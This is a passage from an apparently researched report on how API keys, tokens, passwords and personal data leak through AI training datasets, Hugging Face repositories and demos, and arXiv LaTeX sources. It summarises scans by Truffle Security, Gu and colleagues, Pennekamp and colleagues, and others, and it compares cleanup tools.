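The credentials were in 6,003 datasets, less than 1% of the total, so a typical dataset on Hugging Face probably contains none. But the affected datasets include some of the best-known collections of text and code for training language models.

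The two scans each found about 30 live credentials per terabyte. The similarity is probably a coincidence, since the Common Crawl figure is for compressed data and Hugging Face holds many copies of the same text.

### What the keys opened

Ayrey gives separate counts for the kinds of credential that could do the most damage:

| Credential | Live | What it gives access to |
|---|---|---|
| Keys for AI services | 11,496 | Paid use of models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others |
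| Database logins | 8,594 | Databases hosted online |
| Google Cloud service-account keys | 8,557 | 3,811 cloud projects |
| Mailgun keys and Slack tokens | 5,885 | Sending email from the owner's account, or access to a workplace chat |
| Amazon cloud keys | 3,343 | Cloud accounts, including storage |
| Hugging Face tokens | 787 | Models and datasets |
| GitHub tokens | 349 | Code repositories |
| Docker Hub tokens | 318 | Container images |

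The table covers about 39,000 credentials, less than a fifth of the total, and the rest may well be less dangerous.

Even some of the credentials in the table gave access to very little data. Truffle Security checked only metadata, such as database names and sizes, not the databases' contents. The median MongoDB cluster held 2.8 megabytes, and many of the databases had names that suggested tutorials or side projects. But 89 clusters held more than a gigabyte, and the largest held 617.7 gigabytes. Another login was for a database linked to a US defense contractor.

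There are few GitHub and Hugging Face tokens, but some could be used to harm people uninvolved in the leak. The GitHub tokens included 223 with full write access to repositories and 110 that could publish packages. The Hugging Face tokens included 237 with write access and 70 that could administer an organization's account. Someone with a write token could replace a model or dataset that other researchers download, the same risk that Microsoft's storage link created.

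Ayrey also estimates that thieves could run up at least $920,000 a year in charges on the AI keys. This assumes they could charge $100 a month, the lowest standard limit for a paying account, to each of 742 OpenAI keys and 26 Anthropic keys. The total could be lower, because a limit is the most an account can spend, and a key may still work when the account has no money behind it. It could also be higher, because the estimate leaves out more than 10,000 keys for other AI services, and some of the OpenAI keys belonged to organizations, which tend to have much higher limits.

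Ayrey says one leaked credential gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal data about an estimated 3.7% of the world's population, or roughly 300 million people. That would make it far more serious than anything else in the scan. Ayrey doesn't explain how Truffle Security made this estimate, but promised details in a separate post. In early December 2026, no post title on the company's blog, *The Dig*, matched that description.

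### Self-leaks and scraped leaks

Ayrey traced most of the 787 Hugging Face tokens to an owner. About 700 were leaked tokens that had been scraped into datasets, and 63 were tokens that owners had leaked in their own datasets.

The self-leaked tokens were in notebooks, cache files and backups that people had uploaded by accident. They were usually the tokens that the owners used to upload to Hugging Face, so anyone who found one could probably control the dataset that contained it. One person who helped run several organizations that publish training data left a write token in a dataset belonging to one of them. Ayrey also found companies' upload tokens in datasets published by a data-labeling firm and by researchers at two AI labs.

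By contrast, all the cloud, Docker and database credentials that Ayrey could trace were scraped leaks. Uploaders may leak their own Hugging Face tokens more often because they need one to upload a dataset there, and often store it near the files they are uploading. This seems likelier than Ayrey's explanation, that almost nobody pastes their own cloud key into a public dataset on purpose, because people don't leak their Hugging Face tokens on purpose either.

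A publisher who finds that it has leaked its own token can revoke it the same day. If the dataset contains a key scraped from someone else, the publisher can remove the key from the dataset, but only the key's owner or provider can revoke it.

### How copying multiplies a leak

A scraped key rarely stays in one dataset. Suppose the student's translation key enters a large collection of public code. One research group removes duplicate files and publishes the result. Another keeps only the code that looks useful for teaching, and a third mixes this selection with web pages and textbooks. The key may get through all of these steps, because the groups filter out duplicates and low-quality files, and a clearly written notebook with a working key can pass both filters. If it does, four public datasets now contain the key, not counting exact copies that other people upload.

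Ayrey found that 44% of the live credentials were in more than one dataset and about 9% (19,380) were in ten or more. Of the keys in ten or more datasets, 99.3% had passed through one of a few large scraped collections. The Stack, a collection of public code for training language models, and its derivatives contained 51,571 different live keys. Dolma, a family of datasets from the Allen Institute for AI, contained 28,110, some of which were also in The Stack. Two nearly identical copies of a dataset derived from The Stack contained the same 19,977 live keys.

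The most widely copied credential was a key for Infura, a service that connects applications to blockchains. It appeared in 10,162 places across 1,131 datasets, almost a fifth of the 6,003 datasets with live credentials. Many of the datasets containing this key may have nothing else in common.

Revoking the Infura key at its source would disable every copy. Ayrey writes that it would do nothing about the other 1,130 copies, but this contradicts Ayrey's advice later in the same post.

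Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) covers The Stack v3, a newer snapshot of 224 million GitHub repositories that ends in August 2025. In July 2026, nearly a year later, the company tested the credentials in it and found 543,699 that worked. Half had been public for more than 784 days, judging by when someone last changed the file. Adding this total to the one from the Hugging Face scan would probably count many keys twice.

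The count includes 33,343 Google API keys. Google uses the same format for Gemini keys, which can cost their owners money if others use them, and for map keys, which are meant to be visible in a web page. Some of the "exposed" credentials may therefore be keys that their owners had good reason to publish.

Truffle Security also reports 3.72 live credentials per million files last changed in 2014, and 11.62 per million for 2025. The increase doesn't show that developers have become more careless, because the company counted only credentials that still worked, and owners of the older ones have had another decade to revoke them or close their accounts.

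Another follow-up, Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights*, combined Amazon keys from Hugging Face, code repositories, container images and other public sources. In August 2026 the company retested 10,616 keys that had worked when it first found them, and 88% still worked. Among the accounts whose spending it could see, the median for July was three cents, which helps explain why so few owners had noticed or cared. Nine accounts had spent more than $10,000.

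According to the same follow-up, Hugging Face is the largest single source of leaked Amazon keys, with 8,482 live keys in 3,394 datasets. Ayrey's scan had found only 3,343 live keys. Truffle Security doesn't explain the difference, but the larger figure may include keys that worked when the company found them and had stopped working by the other count.

Keys may also affect the models trained on these datasets. Ayrey says that leaked keys end up "folded into model weights", but finding a key in a dataset doesn't show that a model can repeat it. Leon suggests that models recommend writing keys into code because their training data contains so many examples of it. Expired and fake keys would have the same effect, since training doesn't distinguish them from working ones. This explanation is plausible, but Leon didn't test it and acknowledges that other training data and later adjustments also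 shape what a model recommends.

### Keys pasted into chatbots

Someone pasted the Infura key into a ChatGPT conversation, not a code repository. That conversation became part of WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations, and other people copied the key when they reused WildChat in their own datasets.

Ayrey found a similar case in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of conversations. A user had asked a chatbot about code that contained a live Amazon key linked to a Brazilian lending company. The conversation also appeared in about 18 copies of the collection.

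People often paste code that isn't working into a chatbot, and they are likely to include whatever the code needs to run, such as keys. They may think of the conversation as private, or not think about it at all. A company that searches GitHub and its own websites for its keys won't find one that an employee pasted into a chat.

Conversation datasets also differ from scraped ones in who makes the key public. A key in The Stack was already on GitHub, but a key in a chat log may not have been public until someone published the log. In that case, the publisher has a better chance of preventing the leak than someone who collects pages that are already online.

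Keys in conversations can also leak without a dataset. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* reports that an outsider downloaded users' prompts from Together AI, a company that runs models for others, and tested the secrets in them. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that the security company Dragos put decoy credentials into about two million prompts to AI services, and that third parties later used some of them.

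AI-generated images can also carry credentials. *Hugging Face security analysis*, by it4sec, summarizes a talk in which Ayrey described API keys inside PNG files. ComfyUI, a popular image-making tool, could save the user's whole workflow in the image's metadata, including the prompts and any keys. Someone who only viewed the images in such a dataset would not see the keys.

### Personal data in DataComp CommonPool

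Training datasets also contain personal data, which, unlike credentials, can't be revoked. Hugging Face's *Experimenting with Automatic PII Detection on the Hub using Presidio* (2024) noted a "concerning trend" of undocumented private information about individuals in the datasets the company hosts. Hugging Face began testing Presidio, a Microsoft tool that detects names, identity numbers and similar details.

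*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) used the same tool to examine DataComp CommonPool, one of the largest public collections of captioned images. CommonPool's makers gathered its 12.8 billion samples from Common Crawl's 2014 to 2022 snapshots of the web. They publish it as a table of links, captions and other details, with a program that downloads the images.

The makers had warned users that "it is highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset". They also ran face-detection software, and the download program blurs every detected face unless the user turns blurring off.

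Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1% of the dataset, 12.8 million samples, in April 2025. They used software to read the text in the images, then used Presidio to search this text and the captions for signs of personal data. Presidio raised many false alarms, for example by mistaking random digits for account numbers, so they checked the flagged images by hand. They found credit cards, driver's licenses, passports, US Social Security numbers and birth certificates, including some children's documents.

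To count résumés, the researchers searched for words such as "curriculum vitae" and downloaded 3,634 matching images. Of these, 805 showed a legible résumé or cover letter that wasn't obviously fake. The researchers then looked for each person online and confirmed 168 by matching at least three details, such as a job title, a city and a graduation year. The sample was a thousandth of the dataset, so this suggests about 168,000 in the whole dataset, with a 95% confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000. Hong and colleagues report "at least" 136,000 because their search would miss many résumés. Some of the résumés they found gave the applicant's home address or disability status, and some gave details of other people, such as the birth dates of the applicant's children.

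They tested the face blurring on 100,000 random samples with a second, more accurate detector. It detected faces in 1,445 images where the first had found none, and a manual check confirmed human faces in 854. At that rate, CommonPool contains about 109 million images with faces that the program doesn't blur, though the researchers again report the low end of their range, 100 million. Most of these faces covered less than 400 pixels, so it would be hard to recognize someone from the face alone. But some were clear, and 52 of the 854 images came with a name.

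The blurring program needs the position of every detected face, so CommonPool publishes those positions, but publishing them also makes it easy to extract the faces.

Publishing links instead of images gives people some control. If a website removes a photo, later users of CommonPool can't download it from there. In the sample, 21.4% of the links no longer worked. But the captions remain in the table, earlier users still have the images, and the same picture may be on another site. Someone who wants to be removed also has to know they are in the dataset. One person found their medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier dataset of the same type, and asked to have them removed. One of its makers replied that the website was responsible, because the dataset didn't host any images.

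Legal protection depends on where people live and who uses the data. Hong and colleagues argue that the European Union's data protection law covers most of the personal information they found, even though it was already online. The laws of California and Oregon exempt much information that is "publicly available", but a leaked file might not qualify.

### Why the best-documented datasets show the most leaks

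The Stack and Dolma have some of the highest counts in Ayrey's scan, but their contents are also unusually open to inspection, so the counts don't show that their developers were more careless than others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the training data for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini private, so nobody outside the companies can scan it. If these companies also collect public code and web pages, they collect the same leaked keys, and only they know whether they filter them out.

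The Stack v3 contains 58 billion files and has about nine live credentials per million files. Ayrey gives the number of live keys in each large collection but not the rate per file, so the scan can't show whether The Stack's makers filtered their data better or worse than the makers of smaller datasets. Ayrey could also link datasets to the models trained on them because the datasets' public descriptions documented that use.

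Anyone can download and search an open dataset such as The Stack, so including a leaked key in one creates another public copy, whereas a company that trains on the key in private does not. Hong and colleagues describe a similar problem with personal data. Information scattered across the web has some protection because it is hard to find, and gathering it in one dataset removes that protection. The same applies to a key in an obscure repository, especially if the owner has since deleted the original.

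Ayrey nonetheless says that dataset authors didn't cause the problem, since the keys had leaked before anyone collected them. Leon takes the same view of Common Crawl and argues that it shouldn't have to remove secrets from a record of the public web. This argument is reasonable for an archive, whose value depends on being complete. It is less convincing for training datasets, because their makers already remove duplicates and low-quality text and could scan for live keys at the same stage.

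Hong and colleagues recognize that audits like theirs might encourage developers to reveal even less about their data, for fear of lawsuits. They respond that developers were already secretive before anyone audited CommonPool. This is true of the large AI companies, but they had little to lose from the audit. Developers who still publish their data have the most reason to reconsider doing so.

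## Model repositories, demo applications and container images

A model repository holds far less text than a training dataset, and most of it comes from the people who made the model, so a key found there is more likely than one in a dataset to have been leaked by its owner. Besides the weights, the repository usually contains a configuration file that describes the model's structure, and it may also contain training settings, logs and cached files.

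Some accidentally shared information is inside the model file itself. Digregorio and colleagues compared what different formats store. The standard format of Keras, a machine learning library, stores a model's structure, weights and training configuration in one archive. The main format of TensorFlow, a related library, is a folder that can include extra files. Formats that store only weights are less likely to include private information.

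Training software also adds files and text automatically. When the student on the Frisian project uploads a model with Hugging Face's training program, the program writes the training settings and results into the model card, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. It can upload a separate settings file too. In the forum post *This model has one file that has been marked as unsafe*, a newcomer who had followed a tutorial asks about a warning on such a file in their repository and doesn't seem to know why the file is there.

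The settings can include private information. SBERT's *Training Arguments*, which lists the settings for a library of text models, has fields for a Hugging Face token and the location of an earlier checkpoint. If the student fills in both and the software saves them unchanged, anyone who opens the file can read the token and see part of how the group's server is organized. An error message can also put a token in a training log. *Git LFS Locking Error when pushing trained model to hub*, another forum post, quotes the message from a failed upload, which includes a web address with a placeholder for the user's token. A program that printed the address with the real token would leave it in the log.

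Cached files are a risk because Hugging Face's client software saves the user's token in a cache folder. Aikido's *huggingface-hub is vulnerable to Information Disclosure* (2026) reports that versions before 1.16.0 often let other people on the same computer read the token, which matters on a server shared by a research group. Version 1.16.0 restricts who can open the file, but it doesn't protect owners who upload the cache folder by accident. Some of the Hugging Face tokens in Ayrey's scan got into public datasets this way.

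There is little published evidence of leaks through saved training settings. The examples above show how a token could get into a repository, not that one did. The best-documented cases involving experiment-tracking records are ones where leaked keys put the records at risk. Wiz found keys in public code that gave access to companies' private records on Weights & Biases. The main example for image metadata is ComfyUI, whose image files could carry the user's API keys into a dataset. Gu and colleagues mention an earlier scan of more than 80 million files that found API keys embedded in AI models, but they don't say how many.

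### Keys in demo code and container images

Researchers have studied demos much more thoroughly. Between September 2024 and December 2025, Gu and colleagues collected public demos from Hugging Face, Replicate (a company that runs models for paying users) and ModelScope (a Chinese model hub). They scanned the text files in the demos' code and container images for secrets and found 3,418 different tokens in 4,846 of the 972,546 demos, or about one demo in 200.

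| | Hugging Face | Replicate | ModelScope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demos collected | 938,602 | 25,340 | 8,604 |
| Different tokens in source code | 2,934 | No public code repositories | 197 |
| Different tokens in container images | 357 | 393 | Not reported |
| Who could read a public demo's logs | Any user | Anyone with the random identifier of a run | Administrators only |

The researchers don't say how many of the tokens still worked, so their total isn't comparable with Ayrey's count of live credentials. The largest group they name is 662 RSA private keys, which programs use to prove their identity or decrypt data. Some may be harmless sample keys that come with software libraries. The next largest groups are 145 keys for Alibaba's cloud service and 125 for Hugging Face.

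The scanner found tokens in the source code of 3,400 demos. The other 1,446 must have leaked them only through their container images, so a review of their source code would not have found the leak. Developers usually build an image by adding layers of files to a base image that someone else made. If a developer deletes a file in a later layer, it stays in the earlier one, much as a deleted file stays in Git's history.

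The researchers found one unique token for every 49 images they could download from Replicate, compared with one for every 2,000 from Hugging Face. The way developers publish on the two platforms probably explains much of the difference. Hugging Face builds the image from the demo's code repository, whereas developers using Replicate build it on their own computers, where it may pick up stray local files, and then upload it. Replicate also has no public code repositories, so a key in the code can only turn up in the image.

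The image for one of Replicate's own demos, an official tool for fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new examples), contained a Hugging Face token for the Replicate team's official account. The same token was in the images of 76 other demos. Gu and colleagues say that tokens spread between images when developers build on a base image that contains one. In this case, Replicate's training feature is another likely route. When a user trains a model with a tool like this, Replicate creates a new demo in the user's account and copies the tool's code into it without pointing this out. The researchers found 1,327 demos created this way.

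Only revoking the token would have disabled every copy, because the owners of the 76 demos had no reason to look for someone else's token in their images. Gu and colleagues reported the leak to Replicate but don't say whether the token could change the team's models or only read them.

Developers also wrote passwords into their demos' code to control who could use them. The researchers found 65 cases on Replicate and Hugging Face. Some Replicate developers may have made their demos public and required a password to save money, because the company doesn't charge for the time a public demo takes to start. But anyone who downloaded the image could read the password in the code. One US university had built a tool that used real student data to help students choose a major. Its source code contained the password for an administration page that recorded what students had entered.

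Many demos on Hugging Face use Gradio, the company's toolkit for building web pages around models. *Hugging Face Gradio*, Trail of Bits' security audit of the toolkit, lists a secret for the chat service Slack that somebody had left in one of Hugging Face's public repositories. The auditors couldn't determine how serious this was.

### How a correctly stored key gets into a public log

If the student follows Hugging Face's advice and stores the translation key as a secret in the demo's settings, Hugging Face passes the key to the program as an environment variable when the demo starts. The key isn't in the code or the container image. Other users can see the secret's name but not its value, so anyone who copies the demo knows what to supply.

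The program then prints the key, perhaps because the student added a line to check the settings, as in the notebook, and forgot to remove it. Hugging Face saves everything the program prints to a runtime log, which developers use to find faults. GitHub's service for automated jobs replaces registered secrets in its logs with a placeholder. According to Gu and colleagues, Hugging Face replaced only its own tokens, so the translation key would have remained readable.

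Hugging Face's website showed the button for viewing the log only to the demo's developer, so the student could reasonably think the log was private. But Hugging Face's servers would send the log of any public demo to any user who requested it. Hugging Face had not yet fixed this when Gu and colleagues wrote their paper, so the researchers didn't mention it in the 643 emails they sent to developers about leaks and other flaws.

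To find such leaks, the researchers used software that traces data through a program's code, looking for values from stored secrets that reached a command that prints or logs them. About 133,000 of the Hugging Face demos used stored secrets, and the software flagged 936 of these. The hand check of a random 500 flagged demos confirmed 94 leaks, which implies a total of about 176, with a range of roughly 155 to 200 from sampling error alone.

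The real number is probably higher. The researchers counted a demo as a false alarm if it printed the key only when a request to the outside service failed, but such requests do fail. They also checked 100 demos that the software had not flagged but that they considered especially risky, and found two that leaked a secret into the log. They take this as a sign that the software misses few leaks. However, about 30,000 unflagged demos both used secrets and wrote to a log. If only 1% of them leaked, that would add about 300 leaks, more than the estimated total for the flagged demos.

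Even if several hundred more demos exposed keys through their logs, the total would still be far lower than the number that expose them through code and images. Developers who store their keys properly are much safer than those who type them into the code, as long as they don't also print them.

A demo can leak a token even if the developer's code never prints it. When a Hugging Face developer edits a running demo remotely, the platform puts a temporary access token in the web address, and common web servers log every address a browser requests. Gu and colleagues found 1,807 public demos with remote editing turned on, and 15 of them had leaked these tokens. Anyone who used a leaked token before it expired could have changed the demo and read its stored secrets. AutoTrain, Hugging Face's official training tool, had the same logging setting, and users had made 32,678 public copies of it.

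Logs can expose visitors as well as developers. The software flagged 9,372 demos as logging what users typed, and the researchers had a language model sort them by the names and labels of their input boxes. Most took prompts, but 62 took medical information and 138 took credentials, such as the visitor's own OpenAI key. The researchers don't report checking this group by hand, so it may contain as many false alarms as the first group. Still, visitors who paste a key into someone else's demo can't tell whether the demo logs it.

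### The tokens Lasso found in 2023

The first well-known leak on Hugging Face involved API tokens for the platform itself. In November 2023, Lasso Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, searched Hugging Face and GitHub and found 1,681 valid tokens (Lanyado, 2023, *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*). The tokens gave access to the accounts of 723 organizations, including Meta, Microsoft and Google.

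Of these tokens, 655 had write access, and 77 of those could change organizations' repositories as well as their owners' personal ones. With these tokens, Lasso could have replaced Meta's Llama 2, BigScience's Bloom and EleutherAI's Pythia, which were among the most popular open models of the time. It could also have changed 14 datasets, each with tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month. To prove the access was real, Lasso created a new model repository in Meta's Llama account. Lanyado doesn't report any tampering with the models, so the "millions" of vulnerable users in the post's full title are people an attacker could have reached.

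The tokens also gave Lasso access to more than 10,000 private models. This may be the more lasting risk, because an owner can restore a model that an intruder has altered but can't make a copied model private again.

Lanyado also found that an older type of Hugging Face token, which belonged to a whole organization, could still read private repositories. Hugging Face had announced that it was retiring these tokens, and its Python software refused to log in with them, but Lasso got around this with a small change to the software. Lasso then used one of the tokens to download a private Microsoft model. Owners who believed the announcement might not have revoked their old tokens. After Lasso reported the problem, Hugging Face removed the tokens' read access, and many of the affected organizations revoked their leaked tokens the day they heard about them.

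### The 2024 access to stored secrets

Six months later, in the intrusion that Hugging Face disclosed in mid-2024, the developers were not at fault, because they had followed the platform's instructions for storing their keys. TechTarget's *Hugging Face tokens exposed, attack scope unknown* reports that it wasn't clear how many users were affected.

Hugging Face revoked its exposed tokens and notified their owners, SecurityWeek reported. Secrets can also include keks for other services, such as databases or another company's models. Hugging Face can't revoke those, so developers had to replace them themselves. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported a separate intrusion and again advised users to rotate their tokens.

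### Changes to tokens and scanning

After the 2024 intrusion, Hugging Face removed organization tokens because they made it hard to trace who had done what. Fine-grained tokens had become the default. TechTarget quotes the company's plan to retire the broader "read" and "write" tokens "in the near future", once fine-grained tokens could do everything the older types could. In August 2026, Hugging Face's documentation still listed both older types as options.

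Organizations with a paid Hugging Face plan can now reject broader access tokens and require an administrator to approve each fine-grained one, but both controls are off by default. A university group with a free account has to rely on its members to choose a narrow token.

Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) announced in June a way to publish without storing a token. Many groups use an automated job on GitHub to upload each new version of a model, and until recently that job needed a stored Hugging Face token. Now GitHub can confirm the job's identity at the start of each run, and Hugging Face then gives it a token that soon expires. A job could still print this token in a log, but the token would be useless to someone who found it a month later. Large organizations can also create accounts for automated programs, and these accounts accept only fine-grained tokens.

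In 2023, Lanyado complained that Hugging Face did nothing about users' exposed tokens and urged it to search for them. Hugging Face then added Truffle Security's scanner to its upload system, according to the company's *TruffleHog partners with Hugging Face to scan for secrets*. Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* reports that the system covered all repositories by August 2024. The scanner doesn't remove keys it finds, and users can turn off the emails that warn them about working keys.

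Gu and colleagues found 2,934 tokens in the code of Hugging Face demos and concluded that Hugging Face's scanner misses a lot. It probably does miss some tokens, since every scanner has a limited list of patterns. But it may have found others that stayed public because the owner ignored the email, or because the token no longer worked and Hugging Face didn't send one.

The scanner also can't find a key that never appears in an uploaded file, such as one that a demo prints while running. It doesn't cover Hugging Face tokens that people publish elsewhere, either. GitGuardian's *Hugging Face user access token* reports 114 of these tokens per million code commits the company scans.

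## Paper sources, model cards and software packages

Many researchers don't realize that the LaTeX files behind their arXiv papers may be public. Most other preprint sites publish only the PDF or make the source optional, but arXiv has long required it. According to *Scienceography* (2012), which examined papers posted up to April 2011, arXiv already rejected PDFs that it could tell came from LaTeX and asked for the source instead. About 93% of its papers now have public source files.

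Accessibility is only one of arXiv's reasons for collecting source files. *Why Submit the TeX/LaTeX Source?* explains that arXiv can convert them into future formats, and that younger scientists can learn from how an author wrote a difficult piece of LaTeX.

LaTeX ignores everything that follows a percent sign on a line, so co-authors use percent signs to leave each other notes. The source of the Frisian group's paper might include these two lines:

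```latex
We tested the model on 40 speakers.
% Anke: six of them are also in the training data. Do we say so?
```

The PDF shows only the first line, but anyone who downloads the source can read both.

arXiv's *TeX Submissions* tells authors to leave out unused figures, backups, referee letters and anything else the paper doesn't need. arXiv also deletes hidden files, whose names start with a period, when it announces a paper. It leaves most of the remaining tidying to the authors. In April 2025 it introduced a submission system that prompts them to remove unused files, but only from the top-level folder. Pennekamp and colleagues saw no clear change in the amount of hidden material afterwards.

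### What 2.7 million submissions contain

Pennekamp's team searched every arXiv submission with source files up to the end of 2025 for three kinds of hidden information: files the paper doesn't need, metadata (such as an author's username or where someone took a photo), and text that doesn't appear in the PDF, mostly comments. They excluded anything that appeared in more than two submissions, since it probably came from a shared template. Of the submissions, 75% still had comments, 56% had metadata, 25% had unneeded files, and 88% had at least one of the three.

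Most of this material is harmless. A single commented-out table row is enough to put a paper among the 88%. The researchers sorted the comments with a language model, which they ran on their own computers to avoid sending private text to another company. It classed 44% of the comments as discarded or alternative passages and 30% as LaTeX code, such as parts of tables and equations. Notes between co-authors made up about 8%, and to-do lists 1%. The model flagged 7% of comments as sensitive. After labeling 500 comments by hand, the researchers estimated that at least 3.6% were sensitive, or about four million comments, although people disagree about what counts as sensitive.

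Some of the comments matter to readers of the paper. The researchers found to-do notes acknowledging weaknesses that the published text doesn't mention. Apruzzese and Fass (2026), who studied about 600,000 submissions, found comments in which co-authors suggested not mentioning a paper's limitations.

Photos can reveal where an author works and lives. Pennekamp's team found location data in 7,326 submissions, 235 of which contained different locations within commuting distance of each other. The team examined ten of the 235, and nine included both research buildings and residential areas. They also found 269 submissions that used LaTeX packages for hiding text or document details in the PDF, but these packages don't hide that information in the source.

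Computer science papers contain more hidden information than papers in other fields, and security papers contain more still. Papers from the top-ranked security conferences contain more than those from the next rank down. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for the size of the LaTeX files, so length alone doesn't explain them. The researchers suggest that this is because these authors write more elaborate source files. *Scienceography* had found that most mathematics papers were a single LaTeX file, while a large majority of computer science papers were spread over several, which gives authors more to overlook.

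The problem has also grown. Apruzzese and Fass measured the share of each submission's data that isn't needed to produce the PDF, using papers from the first four months of each year from 2015 to 2025. The share was about 14% in the first three years, peaked at 32% in 2022 and averaged 27% overall. Images and PDF files took up most of the space, so these figures are more useful for estimating arXiv's storage costs than for estimating how many secrets are exposed.

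### Credentials and shared documents in paper sources

Pennekamp and colleagues report 265 API tokens in 128 submissions, four private keys in four submissions and 171 passwords in 82 submissions. About one submission in 21,000 contained an API token, whereas Gu and colleagues found tokens in one demo in 200. Unlike a demo, which often needs a key to run, a paper never needs one to produce a PDF. Few of the tokens in papers were for AI services; Pennekamp and colleagues confirmed 18 OpenAI keys and five Hugging Face tokens.

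The figure of 171 passwords is unreliable. The main text says that the researchers validated it by hand, but in their appendix, 171 is the number of possible passwords in web addresses, and they estimate that only 52 to 73 of these are real. The main text also leaves out a separate appendix entry for other passwords, of which an estimated 456 to 632 are real. If the two groups don't overlap, arXiv's sources contain roughly 500 to 700 real passwords.

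Nobody knows how many of these credentials are live, because the researchers decided on ethical grounds not to test them. About three quarters of the API tokens were in files the papers used, so removing only the unused files would have missed most of them.

Links to shared documents were more common. The researchers found 1,119 Google Docs links that let anyone read a document and 699 that let anyone edit one. At least 200 exposed sensitive material, including peer reviews, responses to reviewers and meeting minutes, in one case with links to video recordings. In 18 cases, the researchers could access data about survey participants. The owner of a shared document can cut off access by changing its sharing settings.

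The 74 complete Git repositories are harder to explain, since Git normally keeps a project's history in a hidden folder, which arXiv is supposed to delete. The researchers don't say why these remained, but the authors may have submitted them before arXiv had this rule or given the folder another name.

### Searching comments with a language model

*You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd* covers a random sample of 100,000 submissions and searches more thoroughly for passwords written in ordinary sentences. For example, a co-author might mention the username and password for the project website, each a single word. Neither has the fixed format of an API key, so a pattern-based scanner will probably miss them.

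To choose a tool, the researchers wrote 300 artificial comments, hid them among real ones and tested 25 language models. The model they selected, Qwen-2.5 72B, found all 50 comments with credentials and raised two false alarms. TruffleHog, the scanner that Hugging Face uses, found only four of them. It may find a larger share of the keys in model repositories, where developers are more likely to leave keys in a standard format.

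In the real papers, the model found 47 login credentials, including some for email accounts, a GitHub account and paper submission sites. The researchers checked each one by hand but didn't try to log in. At the same rate, all of arXiv would contain well over 1,000 credentials. The researchers also found 28 cases in which files or links exposed private model weights or training data.

The model flagged 9,926 papers, or 9.9% of the sample. The 88% in the larger study covers all unusual hidden material, sensitive or not, so the two figures don't conflict. The 9.9% may be too high, because most of the flags were for personal data, and in the test 11 of the model's 55 flags of that type were false alarms. The researchers reviewed only about a tenth of the sample's flags for personal data, peer review and disputes between authors.

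The whole search, including the download, cost about $90, which a malicious searcher could easily afford. To find out whether anyone was already searching paper sources, Pennekamp's team put links in the source of a paper posted in May 2025 and watched for visitors. People or programs opened the links that appeared in the PDF, but none of those that appeared only in the source. This is mildly reassuring, but the test covered only one paper, and someone can collect passwords from a source file without opening its links.

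### The source of the 2023 GPT-4 paper

The best-known case of revealing comments is *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 paper in which Microsoft researchers described early experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4. Soon after it appeared, a Twitter user pointed out material in its source that was missing from the PDF. According to Pennekamp and colleagues, the comments and unused files were about how likely GPT-4 was to produce toxic text and how it complied with intellectual property law.

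They write that the paper omitted these details on purpose. Somebody clearly chose to remove them, but the source doesn't show why. The authors may have wanted to avoid criticism of the model or decided that the results weren't ready to publish. Readers should therefore be careful about treating a discarded draft as a suppressed finding.

When Pennekamp's team re-examined the source, they found 206 files that the paper didn't need, 77% of the total. They then ran the cleaning tool that Google's researchers had released several years earlier. It removed all the material that had caused the controversy, but it also deleted a file the paper needed and changed the content of some code listings. The tool could have prevented the leak, but someone would have had to restore the file and correct the listings by hand.

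### How well cleaning tools work

arXiv's help page offers a one-line script that removes comments and points to Google's tool, *arxiv-latex-cleaner*, which removes unused files too. It warns authors to use Google's tool with care and offers no support for it. Pennekamp and colleagues tested these and other tools on the 2.32 million papers that they could still turn into PDFs. They also built their own, ALC-NG.

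| | One-line script | Google's tool | ALC-NG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes comments | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Removes unused files | No | Yes | Yes |
| Removes metadata | No | No | Yes |
| Papers from which it removed something | 95% | 91% | 98% |
| Papers it broke or visibly changed | 4% | 19% | 15% |

The percentage of papers from which a tool removed something doesn't measure how thoroughly it cleaned them. The script handles only the simplest comments, which nearly every paper contains. After running Google's tool, the researchers still found 362 pieces of text that matched their patterns for sensitive content.

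Both the script and Google's tool search for patterns in the text. A percent sign usually starts a comment, but in a code sample it may be part of the code, and deleting the rest of that line changes the paper. ALC-NG analyzes the document's structure to tell the two apart, and it records which files LaTeX opens while producing the PDF. In the researchers' tests, it cleaned papers more thoroughly than the others but broke or changed about one paper in seven, so authors need to compare the PDFs from before and after cleaning.

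Few authors use any of these tools. Google's tool leaves a recognizable trace when it mishandles one type of comment, and the researchers found this trace in only 538 submissions. This count excludes users whose papers had no such comment, but the researchers' survey also suggests low use. Of the 112 authors who responded, 11% regularly used a cleaning tool, and only 41% had known that their source files were public and what this meant. These authors were contacted because their sources contained open links or credentials, so they may be less careful than most.

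### Why a corrected version leaves the old source public

An author who notices a leak before arXiv announces the paper can take back the submission and fix it. After the announcement, the author can only add a new version alongside the old ones, according to *To replace an article*.

Apruzzese and Fass, however, write that a new version's source overwrites the old one, and they advised authors whose papers had leaks to upload a new version. They were wrong about the overwriting, since Pennekamp's team downloaded the sources of multiple versions for 1.1 million papers. The mistake probably came from the copy of arXiv that Apruzzese and Fass used, which holds only one version of each paper. An author who only followed their advice would have left the leaked material online.

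Seven of the authors whom Pennekamp's team warned replied that they had uploaded a clean version, apparently unaware that the old source was still available.

arXiv can block access to a source file if an author asks, but it doesn't advertise this option, and other organizations, such as the Internet Archive, hold their own copies. Blocking hasn't always worked, either. In 2025 the researchers noticed that arXiv had hidden the download link for some sources but would still send the files to anyone who requested them. arXiv told them that this was a bug and that it had just fixed it.

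Warning authors was also difficult. arXiv refused to share submitters' email addresses, to protect their privacy, and didn't reply when the researchers asked it to pass on the warnings. The researchers had to collect addresses from the papers, and sent warnings for 1,141 papers to 2,660 authors.

### The Claude Code source map

Software developers can also publish more than they intend when they turn working files into a product. On 31 March 2026, security researcher Chaofan Shou found that Anthropic had accidentally made Claude Code's source code public.

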